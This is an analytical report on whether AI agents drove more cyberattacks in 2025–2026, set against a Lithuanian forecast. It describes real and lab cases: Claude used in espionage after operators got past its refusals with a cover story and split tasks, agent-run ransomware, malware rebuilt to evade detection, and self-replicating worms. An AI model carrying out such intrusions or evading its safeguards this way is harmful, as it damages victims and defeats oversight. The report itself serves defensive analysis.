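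AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Reporting that it caught hackers makes a company look vigilant and its model look powerful. Security firms have a reason to stress the threat too, because they sell protection against it. Hughes and colleagues point out that these companies generally don't publish the data behind their reports, so outsiders can't check how typical the cases are.

Stolen accounts make misuse harder to trace because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google found that prices for access through these accounts more than doubled on criminal marketplaces in 2026. The increase suggests that criminals want the mainstream models, although a smaller supply of stolen accounts would also raise prices.

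If attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, AI companies have no record of that use. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that it has no direct way to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools, though it monitors the market for such tools.

This gap in the evidence is more serious when open-weight models are nearly as capable as closed ones. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. A company's safeguards may therefore delay misuse of a new ability by only about that long.

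Forum members' complaints that offline models are slow and much worse than commercial ones seem to contradict this estimate. The difference is probably due to hardware, since the best open models need powerful servers and many forum members run smaller models on their own computers. State-backed groups and rich criminal gangs can afford the servers, so they have the most to gain from open models and are best able to keep their use of AI out of the companies' reports.

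## Can AI carry out most of an attack by itself?

AI agents have done most of the technical work in several real attacks since 2025, while people chose the victims, supplied the servers and decided what to do with the stolen data. CTAC's analysts expected attackers to go further in 2026 and use malware with an AI agent inside it. Researchers built such malware in a laboratory that year, but no public report up to early December describes its use in a real attack.

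### The forecast for 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania predicted that autonomous AI malware would make "a grand debut" in 2026. Its analysts imagine malware with an embedded agent that would make decisions, adapt its communication with the attacker's servers and copy out data more efficiently. They also think "AI-assisted or agent-based malware" could cause at least one large-scale incident during the year.

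However, the analysts think malware that runs a language model on the infected machine would be hard to keep hidden. The model needs far more processing power than ordinary malware, so it would slow the machine and leave traces that defenders could detect.

The forecast contains two predictions, and the one about malware with its own agent is stronger because such malware would be new. "AI-assisted" malware already existed in 2025, and the term could even cover a virus whose author had help from a chatbot, so only the scale would be new.

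### Where the model runs

Some malware uses an AI model while it runs on the victim's computer. The attacker writes both the program and its questions in advance. The program sends a question to a model running elsewhere, runs the commands it gets back, then continues with its fixed plan. If the model's provider closes the account or the victim's network blocks the connection, this part of the attack fails.

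When a human operator directs an AI agent, the operator gives the model a goal, such as getting into a certain network. Software runs each command the model writes and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or a person has to approve something. The model runs outside the victim's network, so the victim sees only commands that a human hacker could also have sent.

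Malware that carries its own agent uses the same loop, but it runs the model on machines the attacker has taken over, so no AI company can cut it off. It could also keep going without contact with its maker. CTAC's analysts point to one difficulty, which is that the captured machines must be powerful enough to run the model.

### Malware that queried a model in 2025

The first known case from a real attack is the malware LameHug. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described it in July 2025 after someone impersonating a ministry official emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies. LameHug sent written instructions to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Qwen returned commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence,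 to APT28, a hacking group of Russian military intelligence.

CTAC's analysts date the first observations of such malware to August, which is about a month too late. The mistake is surprising because Ukraine is one of CTAC's partners. The analysts also write that the queries pass through the attacker's control servers, but LameHug contacted Hugging Face directly.

The August date fits PromptLock better. Late that month, the security company ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, after finding samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model to write its scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by New York University researchers, who had uploaded it while testing. The university published an article on the research on 28 August, according to the reading list in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked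 by autonomous AI platform*. If the analysts meant PromptLock, they first observed an academic experiment.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group named five examples of malware that used AI in some way. Two of them, PromptLock and LameHug (which Google called PromptSteal), were already known. PromptFlux prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it, but Google considered it experimental and unable to compromise a victim's network. QuietVault stole developers' login tokens and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. FruitShell contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools, but did not query a model itself.

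These programs had little autonomy. LameHug's makers could have written the commands themselves, as malware developers usually do. Having a model generate them may make the commands vary between infections and so harder to recognise, but it also adds a point of failure and a connection that an administrator might notice.

### Anthropic's two cases from 2025

Operators who directed agents got much more out of AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped the criminal break in, choose which files to steal and work out how much each victim could pay. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal began with already compromised VPN connections and directed the work throughout.

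Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated operation, which the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The hackers built a framework in which Claude divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to other copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also claimed to be testing clients' defences for cybersecurity firms. Most of their software was ordinary open-source tools for security testing.

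Claude mapped networks, found and tested flaws, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators chose the targets. They also had to approve each move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords inside a network, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic gives times for two typical jobs:

| Job | Claude's work | Operators' work |
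|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extract and sort a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Claude made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

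The CTAC report covers 2025 but mentions neither case. The omission is hard to explain, because the espionage campaign fits the analysts' forecast much better than the chatbots they discuss at length do.

### Did Claude really do 80–90% of the work?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, but it does not explain how it measured this. If it measured time, the figure is less remarkable than it sounds. In the table above, the operators' share is somewhere between 1% and 14%, but a person who leaves an ordinary password-cracking program running overnight also does only a tiny share of the work by that measure. Claude's role was unusual because it chose many of the next steps, which a percentage does not show.

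Anthropic also argues that the operation's speed of several requests a second proves that the AI was working autonomously. It first published a rate of thousands of requests per second, then corrected it. Conventional scanners easily manage several requests a second, so the speed is weak evidence. The company's best evidence is the record of what the hackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did, which outsiders cannot see.

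Several outsiders were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Other researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that would let them look for the same hackers elsewhere. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence.

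Tentler's objection is only partly convincing. Anthropic says the hackers did run into the usual problems with AI, including invented results, and that they got past Claude's refusals by using a cover story and splitting the work into small tasks. The complaint about missing indicators is stronger, because without them nobody could check the attribution or the number of victims. Anthropic also gives no comparison with human hackers, who might have broken into as many of the 30 targets or more.

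Anthropic's September report on later cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists internet addresses and other indicators for several groups. It also notes that Microsoft had independently described one group's method in July. This evidence makes it much harder to dismiss the general claim that hackers run AI agents against real targets, though it doesn't confirm the 2025 case.

### An agent that ran a ransomware attack

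*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Clark considers the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. Clark heads threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company that uses the name JADEPUFFER for the attack's operator. His account appeared on 1 July 2026, a day before the NKSC publicised the forecast.

The agent entered through a known flaw in an internet-facing copy of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched the machine running it for passwords and keys, then attacked its real target, a company's database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and whole databases, and left a ransom note.

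Clark gives good evidence that a model was in control. The agent's code was full of comments explaining its choices, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. When a login to a new administrator account failed, the agent identified a likely cause and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. It also acted on text that someone had planted for it to find. The planted text suggests that Sysdig ran the Langflow machine as a decoy, which would explain how it recorded more than 600 separate pieces of the agent's code.

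But a person did more than the first account implied. In *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* ("The first autonomous AI ransomware attack needed human control"), Сизов (2026) reports that Clark later told CyberScoop a human had set up and directed the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Someone had also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and given it to the agent. Getting that password may have been the hardest part of the attack.

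The agent also ruined the extortion by displaying the random encryption key it created only once and never saving or sending it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. A comment in the code described the data as backed up on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that. The payment address is also doubtful because it matches a well-known example in Bitcoin's documentation. The model may have copied it from its training data, although the address is also a working wallet and could belong to the operator.

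Clark concludes that anyone who can pay to run an AI agent can now carry out a ransomware attack. The case supports this for destroying data on a badly protected server, but less so for making money from the attack. It is also a single case, and WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* notes that most of what is known about JADEPUFFER comes from one company, Sysdig.

### Larger campaigns in 2026

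The cases in Anthropic's September report caused more harm. They date from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company chose the most notable cases of misuse rather than typical ones. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so the cases do not show how much the best models of 2026 could help an attacker.

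The clearest example of AI agents working at scale comes from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the group behind the Salesforce thefts. One affiliate broke into a company that sells online software and used its systems to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the attackers also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker started with one stolen developer token and had full control of a victim's cloud systems roughly three hours later.

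The 2025 Salesforce thefts depended on a person making each phone call. The attackers could also use agents to explore many unfamiliar systems at once. According to Anthropic, operators often set a general goal and did not understand the systems the agents were searching.

Another campaign matters more to Lithuania and its partners. A Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

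The group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have long relied on detection to force attackers to rewrite their malware, which is slow and expensive. Anthropic says capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", make these changes faster than defenders can respond. It does not report how often the rebuilt malware worked against real victims.

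A lone French-speaking hacktivist used AI agents to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The month-long campaign used AI access keys stolen from other customers.

Other operators failed despite extensive automation. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal had earlier stolen keys from one AI vendor, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

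More autonomy did not necessarily mean more damage. A Chinese-speaking group had thirteen agents that ran unsupervised on a schedule, but they collected public documents. The operators stepped back in for hands-on intrusions. Anthropic reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that people generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money.

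Dangerous users may stand out by how well they organise such systems. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, separated high-risk from low-risk users. In the cases above, too, the operators' main contribution was often the software that kept many agents working. Building such software still takes some skill, though Anthropic notes that several groups downloaded a ready-made framework.

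### Malware that carries its own model

The malware in these attacks did not carry the model with it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents a laboratory-built worm that does. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on particular flaws, so installing the right fix could stop them. The new one uses a model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reaches.

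The worm runs open-weight models on the machines it has captured, so it needs no account with an AI company. Guan and colleagues kept the experiment contained and restricted access to the code. The design worked in a test network, where spreading is easier than in networks whose owners are trying to stop it. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reports that some experts see no reason to panic.

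*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether a model could spread through cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. In tests, a small model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of copying themselves separately but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

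This work partly supports CTAC's caveat about computing. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to the common format of four bits per parameter, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of WannaCry. Sending it over a 10-megabit-per-second connection takes an hour. Both the transfer and the load on the processor should be noticeable on an office network.

The caveat is weaker for household devices, because few people check how hard their television box is working. The main limit there is how fast the worm spreads. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, a worm would need a month to grow from one device to a thousand, whereas WannaCry spread around the world within hours.

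Even with an AI agent, an attacker needs a powerful exploit to make a fast and destructive worm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck is an exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and lets the worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya, the most damaging worms of 2017, used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti estimate that if AI let many more people develop such exploits, the extra damage could reach billions of dollars a year. The estimate is rough because their survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round.

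The laboratory worm might avoid the bottleneck by using many ordinary weaknesses instead of one exceptional exploit. It would probably spread more slowly and miss well-maintained machines, but fixing a single flaw would not stop it.

### Did the forecast come true?

The answer depends on what "autonomous" and "large-scale" mean, and CTAC's analysts defined neither. An attack could reasonably be called autonomous if the software chooses its next steps from what it finds, without waiting for a person's approval. The attack must also be deliberate, so a company's own agent that broke into a system without anyone intending it would not count. "Large-scale" could mean many victims or great damage. WannaCry can serve as a benchmark for damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it cost about $1 billion, and that NotPetya cost about $10 billion.

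| Case from 2026 | What AI did | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER | Ran the attack after a person chose the victim and supplied a password | One victim |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | Did nearly all the work of the data theft | About 200 customers of one company |
| Russian espionage group | Rebuilt malware that security products had detected | More than 20 organisations targeted |
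| Guan and colleagues' worm | Chose attacks and copied itself between machines | Laboratory only |

The weaker prediction, that there would be a large incident involving AI-assisted malware, came true if a campaign against more than 20 organisations counts as large. The Russian case fits the prediction's wording best because AI repeatedly rebuilt the malware. The ShinyHunters case affected more organisations, but Anthropic's account mainly describes stolen logins and bulk downloads, not malware. Nobody has published a damage estimate for either case that could be compared with WannaCry's.

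The stronger prediction had not come true by early December. JADEPUFFER comes closest in autonomy, but its agent sent commands from outside and attacked one company. The analysts correctly predicted that agents would take a more direct role in attacks, but so far they have been wrong about where the agent would be. Attackers can rent or steal access to a powerful model, so they have little reason to build a weaker one into their malware.

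## Did attacks increase in 2026, and is AI the cause?

Attacks probably increased in the autumn of 2026, and AI probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much of the increase it caused. Britain's cyber agency saw more AI-assisted attacks from September but published no number. Japanese companies reported 830 data breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, though the count does not show whether the attackers used AI.

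### Forecasts from June and August

On 22 June, ten days before the NKSC publicised the CTAC report, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned that they expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026).

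That is a forecast, based on how quickly the models were improving. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also said that attackers "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", but gave no figures. They may have had secret evidence, which outsiders can't check.

On 27 August, technology leaders warned in an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, of a "limited window" for strengthening defences. They predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the letter, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Banks, insurers and security vendors also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

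The letter is a forecast too. Some of its signatories know what unreleased AI models can do, so their opinion deserves attention. But many of them also sell AI or security products.

The predicted wave of attacks was not yet visible in late September. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had released fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

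### Microsoft's figures for 2026

Microsoft (2026) published a new edition of its *Digital Defense Report* in the autumn. Phishing accounted for 23% of the intrusions the company observed in 2026, up from 7% in 2025, according to Lrytas' *Valstybės institucijos* (2026) ("State institutions"). Government bodies' share of the malicious activity Microsoft observed rose from 17% to 27%.

These figures are shares calculated from counts, so they do not show whether the total rose. If the total stayed the same, phishing intrusions more than tripled. They would have stayed flat only if the total had fallen by about 70%, which is unlikely.

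However, the two years may not be comparable. In the previous edition of its report, Microsoft found that phishing and other social engineering started 28% of the breaches it investigated, which is hard to reconcile with 7% for phishing in the same year. The two figures probably describe different sets of cases, so part of the apparent jump could come from a change in what Microsoft counted.

In Microsoft's assessment, attackers increasingly use automation and AI, which makes attacks faster and larger. The company also reports that attackers can exploit a newly found flaw in well under 24 hours. But its phishing figures do not show who or what wrote the messages.

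The company also forecast a record 72,000 published software flaws for 2026. This forecast was probably out of date when the report appeared, since Google had counted more than 67,000 by September.

### Japan's 830 breach reports

The best count for the autumn comes from Japan, where companies must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The daily rates below are calculated from monthly figures that the Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) published in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access").

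| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

If companies had kept reporting at the early October rate, the full month would have brought about 1,600 reports, roughly nine times the April to June average of 171 a month. The daily rate in early October was also about five times September's. The 1,600 is a projection, and a burst of reports in one fortnight may not continue into the next.

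The increase started well before October. Companies filed 1,256 reports from April 2025 to March 2026, or about 105 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The number for April 2026 was almost 60% above that average, and the monthly number rose another 83% by September.

The table counts reports of both suspected and confirmed leaks by the month the report arrived rather than the month of the attack. If someone breaks into the systems of a contractor that handles a company's data, the contractor and the company may both report it. One attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers.

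Official warnings may also have raised the October figure. A minister spoke publicly about the leaks on 6 October, the commission issued an alert the next day, and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office issued another on 9 October. Some companies probably searched their records in response and found older break-ins. In 24% of the October reports, the number of people affected was still unknown, compared with 6% from April to August. This increase is consistent with either hurried reporting or a wave of new attacks that companies had not finished investigating.

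Reporting habits are a weaker explanation for the largest leaks. In 16 days, companies reported 22 leaks that each affected more than a million people, compared with 19 in the previous six months. A company that loses a million customers' records has little chance of hiding it, whether or not officials remind it to report leaks. Some of the 22 may be duplicates, but the number of serious leaks very probably rose.

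A separate count by the research company Tokyo Shoko Research also found an increase. Listed Japanese companies and their subsidiaries disclosed a record number of leaks and losses of personal data from January to October, ScanNetSecurity reported in *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) ("Personal data leaks at listed companies set new record"). This count covers different organisations, but the two probably include many of the same events.

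The government's most quoted total, about 260 million people affected since April, is twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) points out that it counts many people more than once. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications companies. When Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara presented the total, he said the government would prepare emergency measures, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026).

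### Did the attackers in Japan use AI?

The commission's table has no category for AI, so the link to AI depends on the National Cybersecurity Office's judgement. On 26 October the office described attackers who probed Japanese websites and apps exhaustively, broke in wherever they found an opening, and quickly copied personal data from the underlying databases. The office considered it highly likely that the attackers used AI to study targets and break in, ScanNetSecurity reported in *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026) ("Similar cyberattacks may continue").

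The office issued longer advice on 5 November. It had confirmed several cases that seemed to result from poor basic protection, such as badly configured websites, insecure mobile apps and outdated software. In some cases, AI may have helped attackers combine weaknesses that had been rated fairly low-risk in earlier security checks. But the office did not publish how many cases involved each method, as the news site 日本時事新聞 points out in *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い* (2026) ("High likelihood of AI use in attacks").

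One of the methods it described would suit AI well. Attackers download Android apps offered in Japan, examine how each app communicates with its company's servers, and design a separate attack for each server. An AI agent could do this for hundreds of apps, while a skilled person could do it for a few. This makes the office's judgement plausible, though a group with enough programmers and ordinary software could also have run a large campaign.

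*Double Trouble* at first repeats such a judgement as fact. It opens by describing many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", but later says that many are "thought to be" the work of attackers with such tools.

### What Britain's cyber agency observed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave two different accounts in November. On the 3rd, at the launch of its annual review, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. According to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. On the 24th, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

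The two accounts are compatible. The review covers the year to 31 August, according to the UK NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), so its data end just before the rise began. Besides published software flaws, the later announcement mentioned forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs, which would not appear in a count of exploited flaws.

The "marked rise" is an assessment without a published number. Its link to AI is more direct than Japan's, because organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving recognisable tools, which the UK NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks". These tools let an AI agent carry out many steps of an attack, though developers originally built them to test an organisation's own defences. The agency named Artex as the most prominent. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and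 the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

These frameworks are "noisy", meaning they try so many things that defenders can easily detect them. That helps investigators identify AI-assisted attacks but also biases what they see, since they may miss a careful attacker who uses AI quietly. The finding also doesn't show whether attacks as a whole increased. If hackers replaced older tools with AI agents, AI-assisted attacks would increase but the total could stay the same.

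The UK NCSC judged that AI helped attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but did not make them more inventive. It wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". CTAC's analysts had made the same point about 2025.

Familiar weaknesses can still cause more harm when an attacker checks every system. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems on the internet and one of them has a forgotten password. An intruder with time to examine 50 chosen at random has a 5% chance of finding it. An AI agent that examines all 1,000 will find it, even if it is no more skilled than the intruder.

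The agency followed this on 1 December with the UK NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns about what new models can do, not about the number of attacks. On 5 December, Newsweek reported, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. This is also an assessment, and it relies on the FBI's own identification of the campaigns as AI-enabled.

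British, Japanese and American officials all date a change to September or October. Their agreement is useful evidence, but their findings may not be independent, because the agencies exchange information and the British and American ones had both been following Artex.

### Why is it hard to attribute an attack to AI?

Investigators usually work from what an attacker leaves behind, such as an email, malware or commands in a server's logs, and rarely see how the attacker made it.

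Some attacks leave better evidence of AI use, such as the explanatory comments in the code from the JADEPUFFER ransomware case or traces of a known framework. AI companies' records of misuse also help, but Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that the most capable attackers may choose other models to avoid detection.

Victims also have a reason to blame AI, because an AI attack sounds more excusable than failing to patch a server. 日本時事新聞 argues that Japanese companies cannot meet their responsibility to customers just by explaining that an advanced AI attack hit them.

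Even perfect records of AI use would not show how many attacks AI caused. Suppose a country has 100 break-ins one month and 150 the next, and attackers used AI in 90 of the 150. If all 90 would have succeeded with older tools, AI caused none of the increase, but if 50 of them would have failed or not been tried without AI, it caused all of it. An investigator would have to know what the attackers would have done without AI to tell which is true.

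### The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents. It attributed about 80% of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI.

Security researchers objected to the paper. Kevin Beaumont wrote that it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that the claim was untrue of groups he monitored. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, ridiculed the paper. MIT Sloan then took it off its website and said it was being updated after recent reviews, The Register reported in November 2025.

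Even if the researchers had been right about every gang, the figure would not show how many attacks used AI, because they classified attackers rather than individual attacks. If a gang carried out 200 attacks and used a chatbot in ten of them, all 200 would count towards the 80%. The method therefore could not support headlines saying that "80% of ransomware attacks use AI".

### Other explanations for the increase

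An increase in attacks in 2026 is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause, because large increases also happened before AI agents were common. The number of "nationally significant" attacks that the UK NCSC handled rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. AI may have helped some of those attackers, but the agency began to report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only a year later.

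Geopolitics is one alternative explanation to AI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the UK NCSC's chief executive attributed 75% of attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states. States attack more when they want more information or to punish an opponent, which would fit the growing share of government targets in Microsoft's figures. Geopolitics explains less in Japan, where the companies reporting possible leaks included a restaurant chain, a discount shop and a video game publisher. But states also collect personal data, so these victims do not rule out state involvement.

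The surge in disclosed software flaws probably contributed as well, since Japanese officials found that some victims were running software with known flaws. But the timing fits only partly, because disclosures had already doubled between January and August, while Japan's reports rose slowly until September and then jumped fivefold. If the surge did contribute, AI would be partly responsible for that too, because defenders used it to find many of the flaws.

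Cheaper access to AI could explain the timing better. The UK NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to other companies' models. If this explanation is right, attackers in September needed only a ready-made tool and an affordable way to run it, not a more powerful model.

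The size of the jump in Japan also suggests a campaign aimed at that country. Attackers everywhere could get the same models and frameworks, so a worldwide improvement in AI would not by itself explain a fivefold increase in one country within weeks. A few groups may have found a method that worked against Japanese apps and repeated it. AI could have made such a campaign practical, but the attackers would still have had to choose Japan as their target.

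Better reporting, duplicate reports and a focused campaign could account for much of Japan's October figure, but they do not explain the British finding, which concerns attacks with identifiable AI tools. The autumn increase most likely happened because AI agents made it easier to exploit weaknesses that had existed for years. Publicity then probably made the increase in Japan look somewhat larger than it was.

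### The theft from Lithuania's Centre of Registers

In March 2026, someone stole more than 600,000 records from the real estate register of Lithuania's Centre of Registers, which keeps official state records. According to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*, President Gitanas Nausėda said hostile states were probably responsible and called the theft a matter of national security. He did not name a state in the reported remarks.

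The public learned of the theft only one or two months later, and Nausėda criticised the government for the delay. Prime Minister Inga Ruginienė replied that she had known since early April but could not disclose it, because the Prosecutor General's Office was investigating.

Via Baltica does not explain how the thieves got in, and neither politician mentions AI in its account. The number of records does not show whether the thieves used AI, because once they had access, an ordinary program copying ten records a second could have copied all 600,000 in about 17 hours. Until the investigators publish the method, the case is not evidence for or against the claim that AI made attacks on Lithuania more effective.

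The theft also came about six months before the rise that the UK NCSC reported, and one incident cannot establish a trend. In July, *Kibernetinio saugumo ekspertė* ("Cybersecurity expert"; Tuzas, 2026) reported a Lithuanian specialist's view that incidents were becoming fewer but attacks more complex. That agrees with the official figures for 2025, when total incidents fell by a quarter but incidents at organisations nearly doubled.

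Microsoft ranked Lithuania 57th in the world and 20th in Europe for the impact of cyber threats in the first half of 2026, but a rank does not show whether attacks rose or fell. Lithuania's defence ministry released its 2025 figures in May 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, it will publish the official totals for autumn 2026 in spring 2027.

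## Which defences work against AI-assisted attacks?

Ordinary security measures still work against AI-assisted attacks if an organisation takes them before the attack begins. Removing a default password, for example, works just as well against a fast attacker. Measures that depend on people reacting, such as installing fixes or reading logs, protect less as attacks get faster. Phishing training, which the July news coverage recommended, had little or no benefit in the largest trials.

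### Two sets of advice

CTAC's analysts wrote their recommendations for security specialists, while the news articles of 2 July addressed organisations in general. The two lists differ more than a reader of the coverage would expect:

| Measure | CTAC's recommendations chapter | News coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Remove default passwords | Yes | No |
| Use multi-factor authentication | For administrators | For organisations generally |
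| Collect logs centrally | Yes | No |
| Find and remove forgotten systems | Yes | Only monitoring of exposed systems |
| Install updates regularly | No, but the endnote calls for patch management | Yes |
| Train staff to recognise phishing | No | Yes |
| Continue professional study | Yes | No |

Lrytas presents its list as advice from the CTAC report and adds that technical measures alone are no longer enough. The chapter from the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania is mostly about technical measures and never mentions AI, although the analysts had recommended AI-based detection tools in their report on 2023. Leaving AI out is defensible because the analysts thought it made familiar attacks easier rather than creating new ones.

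However, reading security notices daily or weekly, as the analysts suggest, is too slow for the attacks they describe. Someone who reads them once a week learns of a new flaw three and a half days late on average, and attackers tried to exploit the React2Shell flaw within hours of its disclosure.

Logs raise the same problem. A central log keeps copies of records from many machines where an intruder can't easily delete them. But in one 2026 case, an attacker used a stolen developer token to take control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At that speed, if an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and an employee reads it at 9 a.m., the attacker has already finished. When the warning signs are clearest, software has to lock the account or cut the connection automatically, even though this will sometimes lock out a legitimate user.

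Default passwords and forgotten systems are different because the defender can fix them before an attack. Manufacturers print default passwords in their manuals, so an attacker needs neither skill nor AI to use one. An AI agent can try these passwords on every system a company has, but they won't work if the company has changed them all.

One forgotten system was EPEKIS, a Lithuanian state database that hackers broke into in late September 2026, according to Lrytas' *NKSC* (2026). Officials had not actively used it since 2018, but it still held data on foreigners who had applied for citizenship. The article does not explain how the hackers got in. If officials had moved the archive offline, no remote attacker could have reached it.

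### One-time codes, passkeys and malicious apps

Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. This matters in Lithuania, where the NKSC sent almost 3,000 warnings about leaked logins to 221 organisations in 2025, according to *Lietuvos kibernetinio saugumo būklės apžvalga*, the defence ministry's Lithuanian summary of its yearly overview. In the same document, the data protection inspectorate names the lack of extra authentication as one reason phishing succeeds.

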